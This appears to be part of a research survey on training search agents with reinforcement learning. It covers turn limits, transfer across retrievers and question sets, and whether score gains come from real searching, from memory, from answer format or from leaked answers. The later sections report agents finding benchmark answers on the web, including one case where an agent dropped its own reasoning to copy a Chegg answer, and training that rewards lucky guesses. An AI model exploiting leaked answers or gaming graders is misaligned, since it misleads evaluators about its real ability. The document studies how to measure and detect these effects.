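Excluding cut-off rollouts can also harm training. When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried it with coding agents, the reward declined steadily and training eventually collapsed. Another project had reported that the same technique made training more stable, and the paper attributes the different result to its cold start and more complex training data. A simpler possible explanation is that some penalty for being cut off is useful, because without it little discourages an agent from continuing indefinitely.

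### Why long rollouts are hard to learn from

Long rollouts give a noisier training signal even when they fit within the turn and context limits. GRPO judges every action in a rollout by comparing the rollout's final result with the average for the question, but after several searches the agent may be in a much better or worse position than average. Suppose agents answer a question correctly half the time, but one bad search has reduced this agent's chance to 10%. A good query then raises it to 20%. The rollout will still fail four times out of five, and each time the update will discourage the good query. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) measured this mismatch in a search experiment and found that it could grow as the turn limit increased. In extreme cases, subtracting the average can make the updates noisier than subtracting nothing.

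Several projects raise the turn limit gradually during training. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns often led to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions, and ultimately to collapse, so its method starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) does the same for an agent that works with images as well as text, ending at 75 turns. A run with 75 turns from the start did about as well at first as one with 25 turns, then got worse. Both of these runs used a training method called OPD instead of plain reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about plain reinforcement learning.

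A longer limit can still produce a better agent by the end of training. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps by having them imitate their own successful attempts. Agents with the 20-step limit learned more slowly but eventually did better on complex websites that required exploration. On simpler sites the limit made little difference.

### Whether the limit is the ceiling

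The turn limit probably doesn't constrain agents on the usual multi-hop questions. They can usually find the evidence in a few searches, and most of Zhao and colleagues' agents left nearly all of their 32 turns unused. Outside search, *Elastic Horizon* (2026) similarly found that performance on two tests of general tool use stopped improving once the turn limit passed a level that depended on the task.

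Agents can gain more from searching on harder questions, but raising the limit may not be enough to make them search more. In the clearest test, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary agent, which keeps its whole history in one context, with two different limits. The table compares it with TreeFlex on BrowseComp-Plus. All the agents started from the same 4B model.

| Agent | Context limit | Searches | Accuracy |
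|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 32,000 | 2.4 | 36.2% |
| Ordinary, trained | 32,000 | 3.4 | 41.5% |
| Ordinary, trained | 254,000 | 5.5 | 42.7% |
| TreeFlex, untrained | 32,000 | 8.8 | 43.6% |
| TreeFlex, trained | 32,000 | 20.7 | 48.8% |

Making the context almost eight times as large raised the ordinary agent's accuracy by only 1.2 points. The agent used some of the extra room, since 12% of its rollouts late in training exceeded 64,000 tokens. TreeFlex scored 6.1 points higher with the smaller context. TreeFlex also used far more computation, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. When the ordinary agent with the smaller context made five attempts at each question and chose the most common answer, it scored 44.0% with nearly as many retrieval calls as one TreeFlex rollout.

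Reinforcement learning added about five points to both the ordinary agent and TreeFlex under the smaller limit. TreeFlex already led before training, so its lead came from how it organises the search. Training more than doubled the number of searches TreeFlex made, while the ordinary agent made only one more. Each version was trained only once, but the results suggest that an agent needs a way to drop failed searches before it can make good use of a larger limit.

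## Whether learned searching carries over to new retrievers and questions

An agent rarely works under the conditions it trained in. Users may connect it to another search engine, ask different kinds of questions, or give it new tools and documents. Trained agents often score well after such a change, but the score alone doesn't show that a learned skill carried over, because the new engine may be better or the new questions easier.

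### Swapping the retriever

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues took three 7B agents, each trained with a different retriever, and tested each one with all three retrievers and with Google. The table gives exact-match scores on Bamboogle and on part of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last four columns are the retrievers used in the test.

| Questions | Retriever in training | BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact | Google |
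|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | BM25 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.424 | 0.496 |
| | E5, approximate | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.528 |
| | E5, exact | 0.312 | 0.400 | 0.424 | 0.560 |
| SimpleQA | BM25 | 0.243 | 0.159 | 0.259 | 0.540 |
| | E5, approximate | 0.270 | 0.169 | 0.254 | 0.603 |
| | E5, exact | 0.249 | 0.196 | 0.265 | 0.603 |

The agents don't seem to depend on the retriever they trained with. When each agent was compared with the other two on its own retriever, it did better in only one of the six comparisons, by 0.006.

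The agent trained with exact E5 answers 17 more of Bamboogle's 125 questions with Google than with E5. Google ranks pages from the whole web, while E5 searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the better engine could explain the gain even if the agent learned no transferable skill. To tell, we would also need the untrained model's scores with the same prompt and engines, which are missing. Suppose it scored 0.25 with E5. If it scored 0.39 with Google, training would add about 0.17 with either engine, and the skill would have carried over in full. If it scored 0.50 with Google, training would add only 0.06 there.

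Two other results suggest that much of the improvement comes from the search engine. Search-o1, the prompted agent without search training that Zheng and colleagues tested, gained 15.2 points on Bamboogle when it moved from Wikipedia to the web, slightly more than the 13.6 points here. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with a strong vector-based retriever on BrowseComp-Plus, the 32B Search-R1 agent improved from 3.86% to 10.36%, and Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, improved from 3.49% to the same 10.36%. Qwen3-32B is an imperfect control because it is not the model that Search-R1 started from and it used a different prompt.

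Jin and colleagues conclude that a stronger engine consistently improves results, but some of their scores don't fit this. On SimpleQA, all three agents did worse with approximate E5 than with BM25. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, every combination scored between 0.273 and 0.333, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The engine's settings matter too. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports that BM25 can supply most of the needed documents on BrowseComp-Plus if it is well configured and returns enough results, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents saw only five results per query.

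Zhao and colleagues changed the documents instead of the ranking. They trained agents on either the usual Wikipedia corpus or a repaired version with the missing documents restored, then tested them all on the repaired version. Agents trained on the usual corpus scored two to six points lower than those trained on the repaired one. After the researchers removed the training questions whose evidence was missing, the gap shrank to about a point or less, and neither corpus was consistently better. The lower scores therefore came mostly from training on questions whose evidence the agent could not retrieve, while moving to a fuller corpus did little harm in itself.

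### Habits under a new retriever

Jin and colleagues' table contains only scores, so it doesn't show, for example, whether the agent trained with BM25, which had learned to search more often, kept doing so with Google. Yang and colleagues measured behaviour directly. Without retraining them, they tested agents trained with E5 using BM25 and BGE, another vector-based retriever. The corpus was the same Wikipedia copy, with the same planted echoes.

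| Measure | 7B agent | E5 | BGE | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference, 8 echoes | Untrained | 58.8% | 61.7% | 60.6% |
| | Exact-match training | 67.7% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| | EchoSpec | 28.9% | 29.4% | 25.1% |
| Abstention, evidence deleted | Exact-match training | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| | EchoSpec | 37.6% | 36.3% | 34.3% |
| Searches, 8 echoes | Search-R1 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| | EchoSpec | 2.81 | 2.92 | 3.05 |

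This test includes the untrained model, so it can separate the effect of training from that of the engine. EchoSpec outperforms the untrained model by 30 points with E5 and by slightly more with the other two. The Llama-3.1-8B version behaved similarly, deferring on 30.5% of questions with BGE and 24.0% with BM25.

Unwanted behaviors carried over just as reliably. The exact-match agent almost never abstained, whichever retriever it used, and Search-R1 always stopped after about two searches when the corpus contained eight echoes.

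The abstention figures are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the agents abstained with the new retrievers when the evidence was intact. They also used E5 to check that the answers had been deleted, so BM25 may have found answers that E5 missed.

Changing the retriever affected EchoSpec much less than changing the wording of the echoes. When a different language model wrote them, its deference roughly doubled. The agent seems to have learned a way of searching that works with several retrievers, but its learned distrust of bare claims seems to depend partly on the style of its training examples.

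### Other questions about Wikipedia

Most papers test transfer to new questions by training on one or two of the seven usual question sets and testing on all seven. ReSearch, a 7B agent trained only on MuSiQue, is an early example. Yang and colleagues re-ran it and two other released agents with the same corpus and retriever. The table gives exact match in percent, with each agent's training sets in bold.

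| Question set | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R1-Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | **39.9** | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| TriviaQA | 60.7 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| PopQA | 40.0 | 42.7 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA | **38.8** | 42.6 | **45.5** |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.1 | 36.1 | **45.8** |
| MuSiQue | 17.2 | **22.7** | 22.2 |
| Bamboogle | 39.2 | 39.2 | 45.6 |

Training on a set gave a clear advantage only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where R1-Searcher led by almost ten points. Search-R1 came last on HotpotQA despite having trained on it. The agents also differ in their rewards and training algorithms, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training questions. Jayadas and colleagues provide a better baseline because they tested their 0.8-billion-parameter model both before and after training it only on MuSiQue. Its average score over the seven sets almost quadrupled in the best run.

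However, these question sets are similar. Their answers are usually names, dates or places, and in these tests the agent always finds them in Wikipedia, through the same tool, in passages of about 100 words. An agent that has learned to look up one article, pick out a name and search for that name can use the same routine on every multi-hop set. Chen and colleagues add that language models have already seen much of Wikipedia in training. Success across the seven sets therefore shows that agents can handle new questions of a familiar kind.

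### DeepDiver in another language

Shi and colleagues tested a larger change by training DeepDiver on Chinese questions from their own WebPuzzle set, then evaluating it on Chinese versions of other sets. The table compares the Qwen agent's accuracy and search rounds after the cold start and after reinforcement learning.

| Question set | Accuracy | Search rounds |
|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle | 27.9% → 37.6% | 1.85 → 2.51 |
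| SimpleQA, 500 questions | 75.5% → 81.9% | 1.35 → 1.90 |
| FRAMES, 230 questions | 35.1% → 44.5% | 1.73 → 2.57 |
| Bamboogle, 71 questions | 48.4% → 63.4% | 1.24 → 2.07 |

The gains on unfamiliar question sets are about as large as on WebPuzzle, and the habit of searching more also carried over. The search engine was the same before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't explain the difference. FRAMES and Bamboogle were somewhat easier than usual because annotators had removed questions whose answers the search tool couldn't reach.

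Shi and colleagues also tested DeepDiver in English, with an English search engine, against two agents trained on English questions. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Question set | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher | DeepDiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPuzzle, translated | 13.7% (1.9) | 15.0% (7.5) | 26.1% (14.7) |
| Bamboogle | 46.7% (2.0) | 53.9% (7.1) | 56.8% (9.1) |
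| FRAMES | 25.3% (1.9) | 33.6% (7.2) | 32.0% (14.2) |
| HotpotQA | 57.9% (2.3) | 56.6% (4.4) | 58.4% (10.4) |

DeepDiver's only large lead is on a translation of its own benchmark, where it sent almost twice as many queries as DeepResearcher. The score there is an average across several graders, and the size of the lead varies from one grader to another. On the other three sets, DeepDiver roughly matched the better of the two rivals, using more queries each time. That is still a good result for an agent trained in Chinese. But Shi and colleagues did not test DeepDiver's starting model in English, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning carried over to English.

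DeepDiver kept its habit of filtering and verifying results in English, although that habit probably came from the cold start.

They also tested DeepDiver on a different kind of task, writing long answers to open-ended questions. It scored 32.7% on ProxyQA, which checks whether a text contains the information needed to answer a list of sub-questions. A version trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.3%. DeepDiver sent more queries (10.5 versus 7.4), so its search habits carried over too. But its answers were also more than three times as long, which gave them more chances to include the required facts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better research.

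### From Wikipedia questions to BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp-Plus is a much harder test of transfer. Its questions describe their answer through scattered clues, so an agent can't answer them by looking up one named entity after another. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* compares 7B agents trained on the same 45,000 questions, 15,000 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASearcher's synthetic set. A language model judged the answers.

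| Agent | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 26.5% | 3.7% |
| AutoRefine | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| ReSeek | 43.6% | 1.9% |
| Search-R1 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| ASearcher | 52.0% | 9.7% |
| SARL | 61.4% | 10.3% |

Search-R1 beat direct answering by 22 points on HotpotQA but by only three on BrowseComp-Plus. On BrowseComp-Plus, AutoRefine and ReSeek rarely retrieved relevant evidence and did worse than a model that doesn't search. The researchers attribute these failures to the comments that both agents write at every turn, which lengthen the context and make training on long rollouts prone to collapse. These two scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a successfully trained agent transfers. SARL's search queries became more varied during training, but its recall on BrowseComp-Plus improved only modestly. The researchers used their own Wikipedia-based collection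 for BrowseComp-Plus, so these scores aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues'.

*CAFE* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BrowseComp-Plus before and after training. Exact match was 4.4% at the start, 5.3% after supervised training and 6.8% after GRPO. The paper's own method, which adds feedback on whole rollouts, reached 7.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore helped, but plain GRPO added only 1.5 points over supervised training, or about 12 questions if the test used all 830.

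The main difficulty is finding the evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 32B Search-R1 agent retrieved between 2.6% and 10.2% of the evidence documents, depending on the retriever, and never averaged more than 1.8 searches per question. It kept its habit of searching about twice, even though these questions need far more searches. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B all the evidence directly, it answered 83% of the questions correctly, so a model of this size can use the documents once it has them.

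More searching isn't enough if the agent follows the wrong candidate. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* compares two strong commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds that both sometimes search for a familiar name that fits a few of the clues. When GPT-5.5 did better, it tended to drop a failed candidate and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept searching for the same candidate. Ordinary Wikipedia questions give an agent little practice at dropping failed candidates, because they usually name an entity to start from.

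For an agent trained on Wikipedia, BrowseComp-Plus changes both the questions and the documents, so a low score doesn't show which change caused it. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) identifies 232 BrowseComp questions that can be answered from English Wikipedia alone, which offers a way to separate the two. If the agent also did badly on these with a familiar retriever, the questions would be the main cause.

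### New tools and domains

Several projects train agents on stored documents, which are cheaper and more stable than the live web, and then test them on the live web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* trained its agent to search ClueWeb22, a saved collection of web pages, and tested it with a live search service. *SAGE* (2026) trained agents with Wikipedia retrieval and tested them with Google on three sets of hard questions. It reports a promising trend, including an improvement on BrowseComp for its 7B Qwen model. All its agents used Google in that test, so the search engine can't explain differences between them. But these differences in accuracy don't show whether the agents checked sources or abstained more often.

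*LiteResearcher* (2026) shows what such behaviour can look like when an agent can open pages as well as search. In one BrowseComp rollout, the agent had to identify an author from six biographical clues. It made 35 searches and 47 page visits and ruled out more than 20 candidates. It then searched for the rarest clue, a childhood nightmare about a wolf, and found Melissa Marr. It confirmed each of the six clues in a different source. The question required most of this checking, since a right answer had to satisfy every clue. Confirming six facts in one source each is also different from checking the same fact in two sources. Like DeepResearcher's examples, this is a single chosen rollout.

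A changed interface can limit what a trained agent does. Chen and colleagues asked the other models they compared to cite sources and state their confidence, but they had to run Search-R1 with its original prompt. Its fixed output format included neither citations nor confidence. Search-R1 can adapt to smaller changes. When Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that permitted abstention, it began to abstain. Its average exact match over the seven usual sets fell only from 38.4% to 34.3%, and its precision rose to 44.0%.

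*Iris* (2026) describes two search agents and the data used to train them. Adding the search data to further training, or using the search-trained models as teachers for other models, also improved results on general tool use and office work, which the search training had not targeted. This suggests that learning to search teaches broader skills, such as calling tools and using their results over many steps. But the gains came from further training, not from giving a finished search agent a new tool. They are also reported as scores, which don't show which habits carried over.

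For specialised subjects, researchers often train a new agent instead of relying on transfer. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) provides questions and a collection of scientific papers for this purpose. Researchers could also use these materials to test transfer directly, by comparing an agent trained on Wikipedia with one trained on the papers and with the model both started from. The medical agent in *QuarkMedSearch* also improved slightly on BrowseComp's general questions, which hints at transfer from specialised to general search.

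## Whether the gains come from searching or from shortcuts

Trained agents usually outscore the models they started from, but a higher score doesn't always mean better searching. Training can also make a model more likely to answer from memory, teach it to answer in the form the grader accepts, or let it exploit patterns in the questions. An agent on the live web may also find a page that reprints the benchmark's answers. The table gives a test that isolates each source of improvement.

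| Source of a higher score | Example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts | The agent already knows where Britney Spears was born | Take away the search engine, or ask about events too recent for the model to know |
| Answer format | The agent writes "McComb, Mississippi" instead of a full sentence | Use a grader that accepts any wording |
| Question patterns | The agent picks one of the two people named in a comparison question | Ask about an invented world without a search engine, so that only patterns can help |
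| Leaked answers | The agent opens a page that reprints the question and its answer | Search a fixed collection that contains no such pages |
| Better searching | The agent finds a document that the untrained model misses | Give both models the same engine and compare the evidence they retrieve |

### Splitting up Search-R1's gain

Jin and colleagues also trained their model by reinforcement learning on the same questions as Search-R1, but without a search engine. Comparing the two lets us roughly separate the gain due to search from the gain due to training alone. The table gives average exact match for Qwen2.5-7B over the seven usual question sets.

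| Set-up | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 |
| One retrieval, no training | 0.304 |
| Search-R1 | 0.431 |

Search-R1 beats direct answering by 25 points. Reinforcement learning without searching gains 9.5 of those points, or 38%. The agent trained on random passages scored 0.241, which suggests that the share gained without useful search results is somewhat smaller.

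The subtraction is rough, partly because the rows don't share a starting model. The two untrained set-ups use the instruction-tuned model, since the base model can't follow the instructions, while the two trained ones start from the base model. When all four use the instruction-tuned model, training without search reaches 0.271 and Search-R1 reaches 0.385, so 9.0 of the 20.4 points gained, or 44%, come without searching.

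The remaining 15.5 points also reflect both access to documents and skill at finding them. An untrained model gains 12.3 points just from reading three passages retrieved with the question as the query. A better baseline would be an untrained model prompted to write its own queries, but the available one, Search-o1, looks unreliable. It scored 0.206 with the 7B model and 0.255 with the 3B model, so the prompt probably worked poorly with the larger model.

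The gains from memory and from reading passages overlap. If the model could answer a question either way, the credit goes to whichever gain is calculated first.

The split changes considerably with a different grader. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, which introduced SARL, reran these set-ups with GPT-4.1 judging the answers, so that exact wording mattered less. Over the same seven sets, direct answering averaged 24.7%, reinforcement learning without search 26.7% and Search-R1 45.0%. Training without search accounts for only 2.0 points of this 20.3-point gain, so much of the original 9.5 points probably came from learning the answer format. The rerun also used different training questions and allowed more turns, so the grader may not explain the whole difference.

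### Better searching on multi-hop questions

If training improved only recall and answer format, it should add about as much with a search engine as without one. Jin and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. The table averages them separately for the three datasets whose questions need one fact and the four multi-hop datasets.

| | Single-fact sets | Multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.227 | 0.146 |
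| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.346 | 0.224 |
| *Gain from training, without search* | *11.9 points* | *7.8 points* |
| One retrieval, no training | 0.442 | 0.200 |
| Search-R1 | 0.525 | 0.361 |
| *Gain from training, with search* | *8.3 points* | *16.1 points* |

Training improved results on single-fact questions less when the agent had a search engine than when it didn't. Such questions usually work well as search queries, so the agent has little to learn about searching. Better recall and answer formatting could explain the whole gain.

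On multi-hop questions, training raised scores twice as much with a search engine as without one. The difference of about eight points probably comes from the agent learning to take a name from one result and search for it. The figure is approximate because the starting models differ here too, but the contrast between the two kinds of question is what we would expect if the agent had learned to search better.

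SARL compares its agent with a Search-R1 agent trained from the same base model on the same 45,000 questions, so both had similar memories and the same opportunity to learn the answer format. SARL's agent averaged 55.4% on the seven sets, ten points more than Search-R1. Its lead was only about five points on Natural Questions but more than 20 on 2WikiMultiHopQA (64.5% versus 44.0%). It also found a larger share of the needed documents as training went on, which remembered facts and neater answers can't explain. But it searched far more often than Search-R1, so some of its lead comes from more searches rather than better ones.

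The effect of question patterns is harder to isolate. Without searching, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B correctly answers 25.0% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 13.4% of those in Natural Questions, even though Natural Questions asks for just one fact at a time. Many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions ask the agent to choose between two named people or films, so a guess is often right. But training without search raised the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by only 2.3 points. Question patterns therefore seem to explain why the untrained model does well on this set, but they seem to explain little of the improvement from training.

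### Rewards for guessing when documents are missing

A shortcut can affect what the agent learns as well as how it scores. Zhao and colleagues trained on 9,000 questions, including 3,321 whose marked evidence is missing from the usual Wikipedia corpus. Those 3,321 would have done little harm if every rollout had failed, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rollouts for a question fail. The researchers checked a Search-R1 agent's eight rollouts for each question.

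| Result of the eight attempts | Questions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1,624 | None |
| Some right, some wrong | 866 | Reinforces the successful rollouts |
| All right | 831 | None |

The agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once. The 866 with mixed results make up nearly 10% of the training set, and on these questions training may have rewarded the agent for guessing. The update reinforces the searches that preceded a lucky guess and discourages those from rollouts where the agent looked properly for a document that wasn't there.

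The three other training methods in the study had the same problem, with 890 such questions for GiGPO, 859 for Tree-GRPO and 698 for IGPO.

Some of these answers may not have been guesses, because the missing documents are only the ones that annotators marked, and another passage may state the same fact. Luck is a poor explanation for the 831 questions that the agent answered correctly in all eight attempts. It must have remembered most of those answers or found them in unmarked passages.

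### Restoring the missing documents

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and trained each method on both versions of the corpus. The table shows exact-match scores on 4,125 test questions.

| Method | Trained on usual, tested on usual | Trained on repaired, tested on usual | Trained on usual, tested on repaired | Trained on repaired, tested on repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 49.5% |
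| GiGPO | 36.9% | 37.8% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 36.4% | 40.5% | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

The last two columns show the scores behind the two-to-six-point gap mentioned earlier, which came mostly from training on questions with missing evidence. For three of the four methods, training on the repaired corpus also improved scores in tests on the usual corpus, so the agents hadn't merely adapted to one collection.

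Search-R1 also rose from third to first among the four methods when the researchers trained and tested on the repaired corpus instead of the usual one. But on the usual corpus the methods were within 1.1 points of each other, too close to rank from one training run each. On the repaired corpus they were 4.9 points apart. Missing documents seem to hide differences between methods, perhaps because searching better doesn't help when the evidence isn't there.

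The same results are good evidence that these agents really search. The Search-R1 agent trained on the repaired corpus scored 39.9% when it searched the usual corpus and 49.5% when it searched the repaired one. Its memory, its answer format and the questions were the same in both tests, so the extra 9.6 points must come from the added documents. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its score rose from 46.0% to 70.6%. On Bamboogle, for which the researchers restored no documents, it fell from 49.0% to 47.0%.

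Agents gained more from the added documents when they had been trained on the repaired corpus. The repair raised their test scores by 8.6 to 9.6 points, depending on the method, compared with 6.8 to 7.5 points for agents trained on the usual corpus. The difference is small, but it holds for all four methods. Agents apparently learn to use evidence better when their training questions have evidence to find, although their individual queries did not consistently improve in the replay test.

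### Questions that memory can't answer

Researchers can also limit the role of memory through their choice of questions, as Zheng and colleagues did by removing DeepResearcher training questions that the untrained model could answer from memory. This reduces the reward for recall but doesn't eliminate it. A question that the model gets right 5% of the time has a 60% chance of staying in the training set, because the model can miss it on all ten of the filter's attempts. The filter applies to training questions, so it doesn't show how much of the agent's test score comes from memory.

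Shi and colleagues applied a similar idea to testing by comparing DeepDiver with other models on questions that couldn't be solved from memory. This removes the advantage a larger model gets from knowing more. Such a comparison also has to include the model the agent was trained from to show what training added.

The most thorough test of this kind comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, which first measured how many existing benchmark questions strong models can answer without tools. Given four attempts at each BrowseComp question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly at least once and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With tools, their scores were similar, at 73.0% and 69.8%. Search therefore added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 but 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which can't be seen from the final scores alone.

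The paper then introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, all 11 models tested scored below 2%. With search, they averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, so nearly all of their correct answers must have depended on what they retrieved.

The same models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. The paper attributes the drop to the models being unable to rely on remembered answers. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of BrowseComp's questions and 31% of the new ones. The models also answered many BrowseComp questions correctly within a few turns, as one would expect if they were checking a remembered answer, but did so much less often on the new questions. Memory probably explains much of the drop, though recent and obscure facts may also be harder to find with the search service the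 models used.

Another test kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer in BrowseComp-Plus. Six models that had averaged 26.1% without tools, again with four attempts, averaged only 6.2% when they searched this collection. The paper concludes that the models use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. But the result also shows that they don't simply repeat what they remember, since their scores would then have stayed near 26%. They seem to give up correct answers when they can't find support for them, or when a misleading document suggests a different answer.

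None of these tests compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they show that current agents can search but not how much of that ability came from the training.

### Answers leaked on the web

An agent that searches the live web can find the benchmark it is being tested on. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DeSA, looked for such leaks on six sets of medical questions. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba. In one rollout, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer.

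They distinguish three kinds of leak: search results that include a site hosting benchmarks or exam questions, pages that contain the question without its answer, and pages that contain both. Another language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. On one set that people had fully checked, it found 83% of such leaks with no false alarms.

The table shows the agent's accuracy, and the last column gives the share of questions for which it retrieved a leaked answer. The table also includes Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Tongyi DeepResearch started from.

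| Question set | Starting model, no search | Trained agent, no search | Trained agent, with search | Leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subsets | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 67.5% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

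On average, the trained agent with search scores 11.6 points higher than its starting model without search. Even without search, the trained agent scores 4.2 points higher, which is 36% of the gain. This share is close to the 38% for Search-R1, although the models and questions are very different. There is no score for the starting model with search, so the rest of the gain again combines access to the web with skill at using it.

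Leaks were most common on MedMCQA, where search also helped most. The agent answered 97.5% of questions correctly when it found both a benchmark-related site and a leaked answer, compared with 84.4% when it found only the site. If it had also scored 84.4% on the leaked questions, its overall score would have been about three points lower, leaving roughly 12 of the 15 points that search added on this set. This estimate assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the others.

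The paper estimates that leaks inflate scores by up to four points on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate appears to come from comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on those where no benchmark-related site came up (20.8%). The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The agent retrieved leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks added at most two points, even if it would otherwise have got all three wrong.

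Agents that find a leaked answer don't always answer correctly. The paper states that accuracy after a leak is above 95% regardless of difficulty, but its results show 73% on MedXpertQA. Leak rates also vary greatly between agents. Google's commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi DeepResearch found leaked answers for fewer than 3% of that set.

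AI companies now check their own results for leaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company blocked certain sites during Humanity's Last Exam and had another model read every rollout for signs that the agent had looked up the answer. Anthropic then checked the flagged cases by hand and marked the confirmed ones wrong. A better detector later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

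The same document corrects two BrowseComp scores after the improved detector found what Anthropic calls unintended solutions. Three more cases lowered the single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 more cases. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. Marking every leaked question wrong can therefore underestimate what an agent can find by itself. These corrections cover only cases the first detector missed, so they don't give the total number of leaks.

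BrowseComp-Plus prevents this problem by confining the agent to a fixed collection of documents, where nobody can post the answers later. But a model can still answer from memory, as the 26.1% average without tools shows. New questions prevent this at first, but once researchers publish them, as they did with *LiveBrowseComp*, the answers can leak onto other websites and into later training data.

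### One attempt and sixty-four attempts

Even when an agent does search better, training may only have made it more consistent at something it could already do. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each question. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Raising its accuracy to 50% would make it ten times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but would only raise its chance over 64 attempts from 96% to nearly 100%. If training only makes a model more consistent, the trained and untrained models should therefore score about the same when both get many attempts. Earlier studies of mathematical reasoning found this pattern.

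Zhai, Shao and colleagues ran the test on a search agent in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions. Half were comparison questions, whose two searches can run in any order, and half were bridge questions, whose second search depends on the result of the first. For each test question, the agent could search only ten paragraphs, two of which were relevant. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts.

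| Questions | Untrained | Trained | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained model on a single attempt (33.5% versus 36.3%) and did better only after about four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do. They also trained a version to imitate correct searches for the same 200 questions, and it solved only 73 bridge questions, fewer than the untrained model.

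The numbers are small. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining comparison and bridge questions gives ten questions gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, but it comes from one trained model.

The newly solved questions were also not necessarily impossible for the untrained model. A question it answers correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Training may have raised the success rate on some questions from 1% to 5%, which would look like a new ability in this test. Lucky guesses also count as correct answers, and an agent with only ten paragraphs to choose from can make many of them in 64 attempts.

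This run's lower single-attempt score is unusual because reinforcement learning normally improves single attempts most reliably. WebDancer's results look more typical, as its general-purpose models became more consistent and also solved some new questions. Greater consistency helps someone who asks a question only once, even if the model could already have found the answer on a lucky attempt.

Zhai and colleagues infer that training mostly changed how the agent uses what it retrieves, because the untrained model predicted the trained agent's reasoning less well than its queries. But free-form reasoning is generally less predictable than a short query, so the untrained model's own text might show the same gap. The researchers also gave each model the passages that the other had retrieved. Switching to the trained model's reasoning raised accuracy by less than two points, within the margin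 of error, while switching to its searches raised the number of bridge questions answered correctly from 77 to 81. This slightly favours better searching over better reading as the explanation, but the differences are too small to settle the question.
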